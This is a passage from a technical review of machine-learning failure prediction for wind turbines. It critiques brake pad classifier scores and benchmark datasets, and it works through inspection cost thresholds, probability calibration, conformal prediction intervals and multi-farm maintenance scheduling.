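### Brake pad scores up to 30 days ahead

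Wang's thesis gives separate scores for each of the seven lead times, using 70% of the cases for training and 30% for testing, but doesn't describe how the cases were assigned to the two sets. The last two columns of the table are reconstructed from the scores, assuming each test set had 283 failures and 450 healthy cases.

| Lead time (days) | Precision | Recall | AUC | Missed failures | False alarms |
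|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.989 | 0.961 | 0.977 | 11 | 3 |
| 5 | 0.978 | 0.961 | 0.974 | 11 | 6 |
| 10 | 0.955 | 0.979 | 0.975 | 6 | 13 |
| 15 | 0.978 | 0.940 | 0.963 | 17 | 6 |
| 20 | 0.964 | 0.933 | 0.955 | 19 | 10 |
| 25 | 0.949 | 0.982 | 0.974 | 5 | 15 |
| 30 | 0.943 | 0.989 | 0.976 | 3 | 17 |

Wang writes that the scores generally fall as the lead time grows, but the fall is small and recall is highest at 30 days. Forecasting a failure a month ahead should normally be harder than recognising one today. Slow wear could explain the pattern if a pad already looks worn a month before it fails. But a model that had learned to recognise certain turbines would also do about equally well at every lead time.

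Each value in the AUC column matches the average of recall and the share of healthy cases without an alert, which is the result of calculating AUC from yes-or-no alerts instead of probabilities. The column therefore doesn't show how well the classifiers rank turbines by risk, which an analyst with time to check only a few turbines would want to know.

Failures made up 39% of the cases, a far higher share than in the working fleet, so the high F1 scores are not enough to show that the models can support decisions, as Wang concludes.

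### Warning times for gearboxes, bearings and generators

Studies of larger components often report how many days before a failure the model gave its first warning. *Data Requirements and Prediction Scaling for Long-Term Failure Forecasts in Wind Turbines* (Begun and Schlickewei, 2024) collects 43 studies in which the warning came at least two days before the failure. The warning came 10 to 99 days ahead in 25 of them and at least 100 days ahead in 12.

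They measured each dataset in turbine-years, so ten turbines monitored for two years count as 20. As a rough rule for datasets of up to 100 turbine-years, they suggest that the warning time in days is twice the number of turbine-years. Individual studies vary widely around it:

| Component and data | Turbine-years | Warning (days) | Warning expected from the rule (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gearbox, SCADA | 6 | 105 | 12 |
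| Gearbox, SCADA | 13 | 17 | 26 |
| Gearbox, SCADA | 52 | 180 | 104 |
| Bearing, SCADA | 24 | 105 | 48 |
| Bearing, SCADA and vibration | 3 | 210 | 6 |
| Pitch system, SCADA | 30 | 450 | 60 |
| Pitch system, SCADA | 65 | 14 | 130 |

Vibration monitoring gave much longer warnings than the rule predicts for small datasets. For SCADA data, the link between dataset size and warning time may exist partly because short datasets limit the warning time researchers can observe. With six months of data, they can't observe a warning 300 days before a failure, whatever the method.

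The bigger problem is that Begun and Schlickewei's survey used only each study's best predictions and disregarded false alarms and missed failures. A model that raised an alert every week would therefore have been credited with an early warning of every failure. The survey also included studies with no separate test, and counted a prediction if the researchers could at least see the failure coming in their results. Its warning times show what is possible in favourable cases and are not a sound basis for planning repairs.

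The US National Renewable Energy Laboratory (NREL) reports in *Wind Turbine Gearbox Condition Monitoring Vibration Analysis Benchmarking Datasets* that there have been very few efforts to validate commercial monitoring systems for turbines. It suggests that a shortage of benchmark data may be one reason.

### Public benchmarks

A benchmark lets researchers compare models on the same data with the same scoring. The Portuguese energy company EDP published one of the field's most widely used datasets, which combines SCADA data with a list of turbine faults. EDP also ran a failure detection challenge that scored models by maintenance costs and potential savings, so false alarms lowered a model's score and early warnings raised it more than late ones.

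The challenge required at least two days' warning. Begun and Schlickewei also describe a freely available dataset of ten turbine-years, apparently EDP's, whose owners did not accept forecasts more than 60 days ahead. Without such a limit, a model could get credit for an alert that came long before the fault and had nothing to do with it. Across nine studies of this dataset, the average warning was 26 days, with a standard deviation of 11 days.

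EDP's fault list gives only the time of each fault. Gück, Roelofs and Faulstich (2024) published a larger, more detailed dataset in *CARE to Compare*. It contains 89 years of ten-minute data from 36 turbines at three wind farms, one of them EDP's, divided into 95 series. Each series has a year of training data followed by 4 to 98 days for testing. The test period leads up to a fault in 44 series and shows normal operation in the other 51.

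Their CARE score combines four measures:

- Coverage is how well the model separates abnormal from normal readings before a fault.
- Accuracy is the share of readings in the normal series that the model correctly leaves unflagged.
- Reliability is how well it identifies which series contain a fault.
- Earliness is how soon it flags the abnormal readings.

Coverage and reliability both use a version of the F1 score that puts more weight on precision:

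F = 1.25 TP / (1.25 TP + 0.25 FN + FP)

TP is the number of true alarms, FN the number of misses and FP the number of false alarms. A false alarm lowers this score as much as four misses. Gück and colleagues count individual readings for coverage and whole series for reliability. To decide whether the model has raised an alarm in a series, they use a counter that goes up by one for each flagged reading and down by one for each unflagged reading, but never below zero. An alarm is raised when the counter reaches 72, which takes at least 12 hours of flagged readings.

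The earliness score gives a flagged reading full weight in the first half of the period before the fault, then reduces the weight steadily to zero at the fault. Suppose a bearing behaves abnormally for ten days before it fails. A model that flags only the first five days scores 0.67, one that flags only the last five scores 0.33, and one that flags only the last two scores 0.05.

This score rewards early detection relative to the length of the problem, not by the number of days of warning. A model that flags the second half of a 60-day problem gets the same 0.33 as one that flags the second half of a two-day problem, although 30 days is enough to plan a repair and one day usually isn't. An operator would therefore also want to see the actual warning times.

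The overall score is a weighted average in which accuracy counts twice. A model that flags nothing or everything scores 0, and flipping a coin for each reading scores 0.5. Gück and colleagues tested an autoencoder that scored 0.66. It did well on normal data but detected relatively few abnormal readings. An isolation forest, a standard method for finding outliers, scored no better than coin flipping because it flagged too much normal operation.

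The autoencoder's score of 0.66 may be slightly optimistic, because Gück and colleagues chose the limit of 72 to suit the same 95 series they used for scoring. A different limit might suit a new wind farm better. Still, this test is more demanding than most because it includes many periods in which the model should raise no alarm.

### High accuracy on the same data

In a later study, *A Real-Time IoT, LLM, AI-Supported Wind Turbine Failure Prediction System*, Saygı, Mahyanbakhshayesh and colleagues (2026) report about 90% accuracy for gearbox and electrical failures, using data that match the CARE dataset in size and structure. This figure is not comparable with the earlier 0.66, because they classified individual readings and did not use the CARE score.

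They also balanced the data. Originally, 12.8% of the readings were failures, so a model that always predicted normal operation would have been 87.2% accurate. They write that they reduced the number of normal readings only in the training data. But they report an F1 score of about 90%, and if that refers to failures, at least 47% of the scored readings must have been failures. The result would then be of little use for estimating false alarms in normal operation.

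Ambient temperature is first in the list of features with the most influence on the predictions, and wind direction is also on it. Both can affect a turbine, but they could also help the model identify the season or site of the recorded failures.

The same study reports 98% accuracy on a small laboratory turbine. The labels for that test came from a model trained on SCADA data, not from failures of the laboratory turbine, so the 98% measures how often a second model matched the first model's output. If the first model was wrong about the laboratory turbine, the second would have scored higher by repeating its errors.

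*Fault Detection under Uncertainty* (2026) uses a benchmark wind farm of seven turbines to test detectors that compare a turbine's behaviour with a simplified physical model. The false alarm rate was about 0.08%, but the method missed three of nine faults. Its developers aimed to limit false alarms, and they warn against relying on the method alone where safety is at stake.

At one independent check every ten minutes, even a false-alarm rate of 0.08% would mean about 42 false alarms per turbine per year, so the yearly count would be more useful to an operator than the percentage.

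### Few failures and unreliable records

Nine faults are too few to measure a detection rate precisely. If a method catches six of nine, the 95% confidence interval for its true rate runs from about 35% to 88%. A year of brake pad failures at Iberdrola would also be too small a sample. A model that caught 11 of 12 could have a true recall from about 65% to 99%.

Adding more cases from the same failures does not solve this. If Pan's 283 failure cases were independent, the interval for recall would be narrow, from 96% to 99%. It would be much wider if they came from around 25 separate failures, because a model tends to classify the cases from one failure all correctly or all incorrectly.

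Maintenance records also introduce errors. *Wind Turbine Maintenance Log Labelling Framework* (2026) describes using a large language model, the type of AI behind chatbots, to label the text of work orders. The model labelled 101 orders "Replace gearbox", which the operator thought was too many. The researchers then read the orders and found that some described plans, related work or a replacement already recorded in another order. One was about a damaged electrical box and only mentioned a gearbox replacement elsewhere.

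A similar review would show how often Zephyr's text search mislabels brake pad cases. Someone who knows the turbines could read a random sample of the 943 failure cases and count how many describe a pad that had really failed. They would also need to read some of the other 1,498 cases to look for missed failures. In *KPI Extraction from Maintenance Work Orders*, Lutz, Schäfermeier and colleagues compared expert labelling with text classification and AI-assisted tagging as ways to calculate turbine failure rates from work orders.

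Even when a record names the right fault, the date the problem began is often a guess. For EDP's turbines, Gück and colleagues had to estimate it from the sensor data. For the two other farms, they also had service reports and feedback from the operator, and they think their dates are more likely to be too late than too early. If a labelled start date is too late, correctly detecting the problem before that date would lower a model's score.

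### Moving a model to another wind farm

A model trained at one wind farm may not work at another, because turbine types, sensors and weather differ. Sometimes it can't run at all, because the inputs are different. The three farms in the CARE dataset have 86, 257 and 957 features, and Gück and colleagues trained their autoencoders with different settings for each farm. Their results show that the general method works at several sites, but not that a model trained at one site can be used at another.

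Transfer learning is meant to solve this by adapting what a model learned from one set of turbines to another. *Supervised Transfer Learning Framework for Fault Diagnosis in Wind Turbines* (2024) applies it to telling bearing faults from sensor faults. This distinction is useful because a technician who has seen many sensor faults may dismiss a real bearing problem as another sensor fault. The data contain eight faults from five wind farms, with six faults used for training and validation and two for testing.

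The two test cases are a sensor fault on a new turbine at a farm that also supplied training data, and a bearing fault at a farm that supplied none. Testing on a new farm is the right approach, but with a single bearing fault, the recall for bearings can only be 0% or 100%. Iberdrola would need failures from several farms to test a brake pad model this way, leaving one farm out of the training data at a time.

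### Repairs, software updates and other changes

Turbines also change over time. *Non-stationarity in correlation matrices for wind turbine SCADA-data* (2021) examines shifts in how strongly signals move together and how these shifts affect failure detection. Such shifts can cause false alarms, as the requests for reactive power did at Chesterman's wind farm.

Repairs cause a problem for features that cover a turbine's whole history. When technicians fit new brake pads, the highest temperature reached with the old pads remains in the data, so the model may still rate the turbine as high-risk. Resetting the features after each replacement would avoid this if the work orders record the date correctly.

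A software update can change when the controller applies the brake, or how it scales or names a signal. An operator could retrain a normal-behaviour model on readings from after the update, but if a part is already damaged by then, the model will learn the damaged part's readings as normal. Comparing the turbine with others that received the same update would help detect the damage.

A random split hides all of these problems, because the training data include cases from both before and after each change. To measure the effect of these changes, researchers could train a model once and report its false alarms and missed failures month by month without retraining it. They can't do this across years with the CARE dataset, because Gück and colleagues shifted the dates of each series by a random number of years to keep the wind farms anonymous.

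### Whether to start with failure prediction

The shortage of failures has led some people in the industry to question whether predicting them is the right goal. Soraghan (2020), who led the data team at ORE Catapult, a British research centre for offshore renewable energy, argues in *Why don't we see more Machine Learning in the wind industry?* that companies are asking the wrong questions of their data. Companies tend to start with failure prediction because the savings are easy to imagine, but then find too few similar failures, and too few reliable records, to reach the accuracy that operations teams need before they change how they work.

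Soraghan would start by linking alarms and maintenance reports to the sensor data. Companies could also identify a turbine's operating states with methods that need no labels, then use those states as labels for later models. This takes longer to produce useful results, and it doesn't always work. When ORE Catapult sorted one turbine's data into five groups, the groups began to reflect the turbine's operating modes but were not very useful.

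Normal-behaviour models offer a partial answer, because they can learn from healthy data alone. Soraghan describes a neural network from ORE Catapult's own work that predicted main-bearing temperatures at an offshore wind farm. For one turbine, its predictions became poor in the six months before a failure. Soraghan calls this promising for detecting anomalies and "possibly" for predicting failures, which seems fair for a single example.

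Testing these models still requires data from failures. Without it, a researcher can count how often a model raises an alert on healthy turbines but can't measure how many failures it would catch. Gück and colleagues needed data from three wind farms to collect 44 faults, and those involved several components.

For brake pads, Soraghan's objection applies more to the labels than to the choice of model. Iberdrola has a specific failure to predict and a decision that depends on it, so a classifier is reasonable to try. Checking the 943 labels and splitting the existing data by turbine and by date would cost much less than sending technicians up towers, and would reveal more about the classifier than a slightly higher accuracy on a random split.

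## Calculations of when an alert justifies an inspection

The accuracy scores of the brake pad models don't account for the cost of an inspection or a failed brake. An operator who knows these costs can calculate the lowest probability of failure at which it pays to send technicians. The calculation is short, but it leads to good decisions only if the models' probabilities are accurate, and few researchers have checked this for wind turbines.

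### The break-even probability

Let p be the probability that a brake pad fails in the next month if nobody acts. An inspection costs I. If technicians find a worn pad, they make a planned repair at cost R. A failure costs F, which includes the emergency repair, lost production and damage to other parts. If inspections always find the fault, the expected costs are:

inspect: I + pR

do not inspect: pF

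Inspecting is cheaper when

p > I / (F − R)

The costs in the following examples are invented. If an inspection costs €3,000, a planned repair €5,000 and a failure €35,000, the threshold is 3,000 / (35,000 − 5,000), or 10%. A true alarm saves a net €27,000 and a false alarm wastes €3,000, so the operator breaks even with nine false alarms for every true one.

Other costs can give a very different threshold. *Cost-Sensitive Learning for Predictive Maintenance* (2018) describes a business case in which each true alarm saves 44 and each false alarm costs 55. In that case, an alert is worth acting on only if the probability of failure is above 55 / (44 + 55), or 56%. Models tuned to maximise these savings saved significantly more than models tuned for the F1 score, which ignores costs.

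The CARE score also implies relative costs, because its F measure counts one false alarm as heavily as four misses. With the invented brake pad costs, one miss is as bad as nine false alarms, so a model with a better CARE score could cost this operator more.

Some wind turbine researchers set thresholds by cost. *Cost-optimized probabilistic maintenance for condition monitoring of wind turbines with rare failures* (2024) compares thresholds by the profit they bring the operating company. *The latent state hazard model, with application to wind turbine reliability* (2016) suggests the threshold with the lowest long-run average cost, given the costs of replacing a part before and after it fails. In a case study in *Methods for Risk-Based Planning of O&M of Wind Turbines*, rules based on the probability of failure led to lower costs than rules based on observed variables. The probability-based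 rules did as well as a Markov decision process, a more complex method that plans a sequence of decisions.

### What a wrong probability costs

Suppose a model estimates a 30% probability that a turbine will fail, but the true risk is 5%. The operator expects an inspection to save €6,000, because inspecting should cost 3,000 + 0.3 × 5,000 = €4,500 and waiting should cost 0.3 × 35,000 = €10,500. At the true risk, inspecting costs an average of €3,250 and waiting €1,750, so the operator loses an average of €1,500 on each such inspection.

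The opposite error is more expensive here. If the model estimates the risk at 5% when it is actually 30%, the operator doesn't inspect and loses €6,000 on average. Whenever an error leads to the wrong decision, the average loss is the difference between the true risk and the threshold, multiplied by F − R.

An error in the predicted probability changes the inspection decision only if it crosses the threshold. A model that gives 60% when the true risk is 20% is badly wrong, but the operator should inspect in both cases because both figures are above the threshold. The probabilities therefore need to be most accurate around the threshold, unless the operator also uses them to decide which turbine to visit first.

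### Imperfect inspections and waiting for more data

If technicians have a probability d of finding a fault that is present, the threshold rises to I / (d(F − R)), which is 12.5% for d = 0.8. If they also replace the pads in 10% of inspections of healthy brakes, it rises to about 14%.

Replacing a part early also wastes some of its life. *Attention is All You Need to Optimize Wind Farm Operations and Maintenance* (2024) presents a planning model that balances this waste against the growing risk of failure. An operator could include the waste in R, which would again raise the threshold.

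The simple rule also assumes that the operator must decide now. Take 100 turbines that each have a 12% risk of failing within a month. Inspecting all of them costs €300,000, and repairing the 12 worn pads costs another €60,000. Suppose the operator waits a week instead, and one pad fails in that time. New readings then single out 20 turbines, which include 10 of the 11 that are still going to fail. The total cost is now:

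- €35,000 for the failure during the week
- €110,000 for 20 inspections and 10 planned repairs
- €35,000 for the failure that the new readings missed

Waiting costs €180,000, half as much as inspecting at once, even though every turbine was above the 10% threshold. But if 7 of the 12 pads failed in the first week, and the new readings again missed one, both options would cost €360,000. The operator therefore needs to know when in the month failures are likely, as well as how many.

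Waiting also leaves less time to prepare. Begun and Schlickewei attribute the common demand for at least two days' warning to the time needed to choose a repair team and to find and deliver spare parts.

### Shared trips, weather and the risk to technicians

An inspection is cheaper if a crew is already going to the wind farm. If €2,000 of the €3,000 pays for the journey, adding a turbine to an existing trip costs €1,000 and the threshold falls to 3.3%. *From Market Signals to Maintenance Decisions* (2026) describes such "opportunistic maintenance" offshore, where operators group tasks when sea conditions allow access or the wind is low. It proposes that operators also respond to conditions on the power grid.

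*Risk Based Operation and Maintenance Planning for Offshore Wind Turbines* points out that minor repairs are often cheap, but the downtime can be costly if weather delays them. Suppose a failed brake would keep a turbine idle for ten extra days, at €1,500 a day. F then rises from €35,000 to €50,000, and the threshold falls to 6.7%. Before a stormy season, the operator should also use the probability of failure over the whole period without access, which may be much longer than a month.

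These calculations leave out the danger to the people who climb the tower. If every inspected turbine had a 10% chance of a worn pad, technicians would climb ten towers, on average, for each worn pad they found. An operator could add a sum for possible injuries to I, but would then be weighing injuries against lost electricity, and the contractors who take the risk don't receive the savings. A separate limit on climbs per worn pad would be more transparent. For example, an operator that accepts at most five would need a precision of at least 20%, whatever the costs.

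Safety can also justify an inspection, because a brake with worn pads may not hold the rotor still while a crew does another job. An emergency repair also requires a climb, perhaps at a worse time.

### Rare failures

If failures are rare, the precision of a model's alerts can fall below the break-even probability even when its false alarm rate is low. In the invented fleet of 1,000 turbines with one failure a month, a model with a recall of 91% and a false alarm rate of 1% raises 10.9 alerts a month, of which 0.91 are real. Its precision is about 8%, which is below the break-even probability of 10%.

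Inspecting after every alert would therefore lose money. The inspections would cost €32,700 a month, while replacing failures with planned repairs would save €27,300. The table shows how this depends on the base rate.

| Turbines that fail in a month | Precision | Average gain or loss per inspected alert |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% | −€2,730 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8.3% | −€500 |
| 1 in 100 | 48% | +€11,370 |
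| 1 in 10 | 91% | +€24,300 |

The precision is an average over all alerts. Some turbines may have a risk well above 10%, and inspecting only those could be worth the cost, but the operator needs reliable probabilities to find them.

If a model was trained on balanced data, in which half of the cases are failures, its probabilities first need correcting with Bayes' rule to reflect the fleet's base rate of failure. If the real odds of failure are 1 to 999, a predicted probability of 90%, or odds of 9 to 1, becomes odds of 9 to 999, or a probability of about 0.9%.

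The correction also gives the model output at which an inspection becomes worth its cost. For a true risk of 10%, the balanced model would have to output 99.1%. With the data in Wang's thesis, where 39% of cases were failures, the figure is 98.6%. Zephyr usually chooses a threshold by accuracy or F1 score on the training data, which is unlikely to produce a value this high.

### Measuring calibration

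A model is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often failures occur. For example, about 20% of the cases to which it assigns a 20% probability of failure should fail. The precision, recall and AUC that Pan and Wang report don't measure calibration, because a model can separate failing turbines from healthy ones very well and still give probabilities that are far too high.

A reliability diagram is the usual check. The researcher sorts the predictions into groups, or bins, and plots the average predicted probability in each bin against the share of cases that failed. A well-calibrated model gives points close to the diagonal. Here is an invented example with 1,000 predictions:

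| Bin | Cases | Average prediction | Failures | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | 800 | 1% | 4 | 0.5% |
| 5 to 20% | 160 | 10% | 4 | 2.5% |
| Above 20% | 40 | 30% | 2 | 5% |

The expected calibration error summarises the diagram as the average gap between the predicted and observed rates, weighted by the number of cases in each bin. Here it is only 2.6 percentage points, although the model is wrong by 25 points for the turbines most likely to get an inspection, because those turbines make up 4% of the cases. Giving each bin equal weight would raise the error to 11 points.

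*An Entropic Metric for Measuring Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2025) notes that the score can also change with the number of bins, and that a wildly wrong prediction may have little effect on it. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) points out that a model that gives every case the average failure rate gets a perfect score. In the invented fleet, a model that gave every turbine 0.1% would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't help in choosing which one to inspect.

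The Brier score measures calibration and the ability to separate cases together:

Brier = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

N is the number of cases, pᵢ is the predicted probability for case i, and yᵢ is 1 if the part failed and 0 if it did not. A lower score is better. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) notes that the original definition runs from 0 to 2 for two classes, while this version runs from 0 to 1, so readers should check which one a study uses.

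*Calibration in Context* (2026) splits the score into three parts:

Brier = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty

Discrimination measures how well the model separates groups with different failure rates. Uncertainty depends only on the base rate. The next table gives the scores for the 1,000 turbines and 10.9 monthly alerts, all multiplied by 1,000.

| Predictions | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Uncertainty | Brier score |
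|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% for every turbine | 0 | 0 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| 8.3% after an alert, 0.009% otherwise | 0 | 0.075 | 0.999 | 0.924 |
| 90% after an alert, 0.009% otherwise | 7.267 | 0.075 | 0.999 | 8.191 |

All three Brier scores are small because failures are rare, so a low score means little without a comparison. The second model flags about 1% of the fleet and finds 91% of the failures, yet its score is only 7.5% better than the first model's. The third model raises the same alerts as the second, but its score is about nine times worse because it overstates the risk.

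### Balanced training data and how to repair the probabilities

Developers often balance the training data because a model can otherwise miss rare failures and still be right nearly all the time. They may copy failure cases, remove healthy ones or give each failure more weight. All three methods make failures seem more common than they are.

The distortion from weighting is easy to derive. Suppose a group of turbines has a true risk p and the developer counts each failure w times. The model then looks for the probability q that minimises

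−wp log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q)

The weighted loss is lowest when the predicted risk q and the true risk p satisfy q / (1 − q) = w × p / (1 − p), so weighting multiplies the odds by w. A weight of 999 turns a true risk of 0.1% into a prediction of 50%. In theory, dividing the model's odds by w reverses this, but a boosted tree model won't match the formula exactly because the penalty on large trees also affects its probabilities.

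Developers can also correct the probabilities using cases that the model has not seen. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve to the model's score s, usually in log-odds:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(as + b))

Changing b shifts all the predictions up or down, and changing a makes them more or less extreme. With a = 1 and b = −6.9, the curve is the same as the base-rate correction from balanced data to the invented fleet.

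Isotonic regression fits a series of steps that can only stay level or rise as the score rises, without assuming an S-shape. Suppose four equally large groups, in order of increasing score, have failure rates of 1%, 4%, 2% and 10%. The middle two are in the wrong order, so the method merges them and gives both 3%.

Both methods need cases with the same base rate as the real fleet, preferably from a later period than the training data. They also need enough failures, which are hard to collect for brake pads. If 12 pads fail in a year among 1,000 turbines, the monthly rate is 0.1%, but the 95% confidence interval is about 0.05% to 0.17%. A corrected risk of 10% could therefore be anywhere from 5% to 16%, either above or below the threshold.

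The calibration of high-risk predictions is even harder to check. In the invented reliability table, two failures among 40 turbines give a 95% interval of about 1% to 17% for the failure rate. Isotonic regression can overfit such small numbers. If the turbine with the highest score happened to fail, it could assign a 100% failure probability to every later turbine with a score that high. Platt scaling is more stable because it fits only two parameters, but its probabilities will be wrong if the true relationship between score and failure doesn't follow the S-shaped curve it assumes.

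### Prediction intervals and conformal prediction

Some models predict a part's remaining useful life, or how much longer it will last. A prediction interval gives this as a range, such as 60 to 140 days. Coverage is the share of intervals that contain the true value, which should be about 80% for 80% intervals. Width matters too, because an interval from tomorrow to 20 years from now would nearly always contain the true value but wouldn't help anyone plan a repair.

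Conformal prediction uses a model's past errors to set the width of a prediction interval. *Distribution-Free Process Monitoring with Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes the common version, which sets aside part of the data for calibration. Suppose a model has predicted the remaining life of 99 parts that were not in its training data. For 90% coverage, the developer sorts the errors by size and takes the 90th smallest. If that error is 40 days and the model predicts 100 days for a new part, the interval is 60 to 140 days.

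The method works with any model and doesn't require the errors to follow a normal distribution. But the calibration cases and the new case must be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Turbine data often violate this assumption, because consecutive readings are similar and seasons, repairs and software updates change what is normal.

*Fault detection and diagnosis for the engine electrical system* (2025) points out that even when the assumption holds, the guarantee applies only on average, which is a serious limitation when failures are rare. In the invented fleet, a classifier that called every brake pad healthy would be right for 99.9% of turbines, so it would meet a 90% guarantee while missing every failure. A developer could calibrate failures separately, but would then need at least nine independent failures for 90% coverage and at least 19 for 95%.

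### Tests of uncertainty on turbine data

Few published studies measure whether turbine failure probabilities are well calibrated. *Probabilistic Prognosis of Wind Turbine Faults With Feature Selection and Confidence Calibration* (2024) presents a method meant to produce reliable fault probabilities. Work from 2025 and 2026 mostly concerns intervals or alert thresholds. The gap also matters to users, since Iberdrola's analysts asked for a measure of uncertainty.

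*Probabilistic forecasting of wind turbine remaining useful life using conformalised quantile regression* (Eftekhari Milani, Zappalá and colleagues, 2026) tested 80% intervals for remaining life on six turbines at a Texas wind farm whose gearbox bearings had failed after 734 to 1,608 days. An autoencoder turned the SCADA data into a health indicator from 0 (new) to 1 (failed). A second neural network then predicted the remaining life, and conformal prediction adjusted the intervals. Each round used three turbines for training, two for calibration and the sixth for testing.

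The intervals contained the true remaining life on 76 to 94% of days, depending on the turbine. That is close to the target, but their average width was 580 to 830 days. For the turbine that failed after 734 days, the average interval was longer than that entire period. The intervals narrowed as failure approached, though for some turbines they stayed wide to the end. An older method did worse. Its intervals were 1,009 to 1,282 days wide, and for the turbine that failed earliest, they contained the true remaining life on only 45% of days.

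Two calibration turbines are too few for the formal guarantee. Each turbine has hundreds of days of data, but they all lead up to a single failure. If each failure counts as one case, 80% coverage requires at least four. The test also included only turbines that failed, so it measured how well the model predicts when a bearing will fail but not whether it will, and an operator deciding on an inspection needs to know both.

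Intervals can also be much too narrow. Eftekhari Milani and colleagues cite a model of gearbox pump failures by Zhang, Vatn and Rasheed (2025) whose 97.5% intervals contained the true remaining life only about 73% of the time. Failures therefore fell outside the interval in about one case in four, when an operator who trusted the intervals would expect one in 40.

In *Chronologically calibrated PCA for wind-turbine SCADA health monitoring*, Liu, Chen and Wang (2026) used conformal prediction to set alert thresholds on the CARE data. Their detector uses principal component analysis, which compresses and rebuilds the readings much as an autoencoder does. They chose its settings on 23 turbines and tested it on 13 others, with 18 faults and 19 periods of normal operation.

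| Detector | Faults detected | False alarms | CARE-style score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation forest with standard settings | 13 of 18 | 17 of 19 | 0.252 |
| Isolation forest with tuned settings | 12 of 18 | 9 of 19 | 0.542 |
| Principal component analysis with conformal threshold | 5 of 18 | 4 of 19 | 0.506 |

The conformal threshold greatly reduced false alarms, but the detector missed most of the faults, including all five at one wind farm. A threshold without the conformal correction, exceeded by the same share of calibration readings, produced exactly the same alerts. With up to 6,000 calibration readings, the correction moves the threshold by only about one place in the ranking. Liu and colleagues attribute the reduction in false alarms mainly to setting the threshold on separate, later data.

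Their results also show how far turbine data can depart from exchangeability. They set the threshold so that about 0.5% of healthy readings would exceed it, but an average of 13.5% did in the normal test periods. The share was about 0.1% at one farm and 19% at another, so an operator can't use the nominal 0.5% rate to forecast false alarms.

The benchmark has nearly as many faults as normal periods, so it doesn't show how false alarms outnumber real ones when faults are rare. At the same false alarm rates, the standard isolation forest would flag about 890 of 999 healthy turbines, and the conformal detector about 210. At €3,000 per inspection, sending technicians to every alert would be too expensive with either detector. Analysts would have to dismiss most alerts remotely, and people may stop responding to a system that is usually wrong.

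Other work addresses related problems. Benabdesselam, Comeau and colleagues, in *Prognostics of Thermal Anomalies in Wind Turbines via Deep Learning*, use conformal prediction when judging whether a temperature anomaly will lead to an automatic shutdown. *Decomposing and Assessing Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Wind Power Forecasting* (2026) uses SCADA data to measure the coverage of 90% intervals for a turbine's power output. Power is recorded every ten minutes, so these intervals are much easier to check than predictions of rare failures.

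### Scheduling repairs across several wind farms

An operator with many turbines also has to decide which repairs to do first, because crews, boats and days of good weather are limited. In *An Integrated Optimization Framework for Multi-Component Predictive Analytics in Wind Farm Operations*, Bakir, Yildirim and Ursavas (2021) built a scheduling model that uses failure predictions to make this decision. They simulated three wind farms with 100 turbines each, and tracked the gearbox, rotor, generator and a bearing in each turbine.

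For each component, the model calculates the average cost per day of planning maintenance at a future time t:

C(t) = [cₚ P(T > t) + c_f P(T ≤ t)] / [age + expected running time until t or failure]

T is the remaining life, cₚ the cost of planned maintenance and c_f the cost of a failure. Suppose a generator is 300 days old, planned maintenance costs $25,000 and a failure costs $100,000 (the failure cost and the probabilities below are invented). Maintenance today costs about $83 per day of service. Waiting 50 days, with a 2% risk of failure in that time, lowers this to $76 because the cost of the repair is spread over more days. Waiting 100 days, with a 20% risk, raises it to about $102.

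The model then searches for the most profitable schedule for all 1,200 components together. A crew can be at only one wind farm at a time, needs time to travel and can't work in bad weather. A turbine stops as soon as any of its four components fails. Each schedule covers the next 200 days, and the model updates the predictions and the schedule after every 16 simulated days.

| Policy | Profit | Component failures | Planned maintenance actions |
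|---|---|---|---|
| Full scheduling model | $63.05 million | 101 | 2,990 |
| Same predictions, one component per visit | $61.15 million | 103 | 2,990 |
| Same predictions, all four components per visit | $56.90 million | 64 | 4,716 |
| Repair after failure | $45.26 million | 2,617 | 0 |
| Maintenance at fixed ages | $39.41 million | 523 | 4,871 |

Profit was 39% higher than with repair after failure, mostly because the turbines ran more and earned $14 million more revenue. Most of the gain over maintenance at fixed ages came from spending $20 million less. Maintaining all four components at every visit resulted in the fewest failures, but it replaced parts too early and earned $6 million less than the full model, so good predictions alone were not enough to get the highest profit.

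These savings depend heavily on the simulation. Bakir and colleagues assumed that maintenance makes a component as good as new and that it won't fail again within the planning period. Their wind data came from the North Sea, but their wear data came from vibration measurements on rotating machines run from new to failure, not from working turbines. When components were repaired only after failure, each failed more than twice on average, over a period that the simulated revenue suggests was about two years or less. The six failed bearings in Texas had lasted from two to more than four years. If components failed less often than in the simulation, there would be less money to save.

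The predictions in the simulation were probably also better than an operator can expect from SCADA data. The intervals for the Texas gearboxes averaged several times the width of the model's 200-day planning period. Bakir and colleagues gave the same predictions to every policy that used sensors, so their comparison doesn't show how much profit would remain if the probabilities were badly calibrated.

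The model scheduled maintenance closer to each component's own best date for expensive components than for cheap ones. It scheduled the $15,000 bearing 76% further from its best date than the $38,000 gearbox. A brake pad is cheaper still, so a similar schedule would probably fit its replacement around larger jobs on the same turbine, unless the risk of failure was too high to wait.

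## Explanation methods and tests of whether they are correct

A failure probability can show that an inspection is worth its cost, but it doesn't identify what technicians should look for. Explanation methods are meant to show which readings led to an alert. An explanation's value depends on whether it matches the model's calculation, whether it matches the physical fault, and whether the reader can use it. An explanation can pass one test and fail another. For example, if a classifier for brake faults has learned to recognise turbines by their work order numbers, an explanation that matches its calculation would list those numbers. A developer could use that explanation to find the mistake, but a maintenance engineer would learn nothing about the brake.

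*Explainable Predictive Maintenance* (Pashami, Nowaczyk and colleagues, 2023) states that researchers and practitioners have not agreed on which explanations maintenance needs. It lists four possible purposes: finding the faulty component, judging how serious the problem is, choosing a repair and understanding the cause. The methods below help mainly with finding the component.

### How SHAP divides a prediction between features

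Wang calculated all the feature contributions in the brake pad interface with SHAP (Shapley additive explanations). The method uses a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among players who worked together. Here the features are the players and the prediction is the payout. The contribution of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

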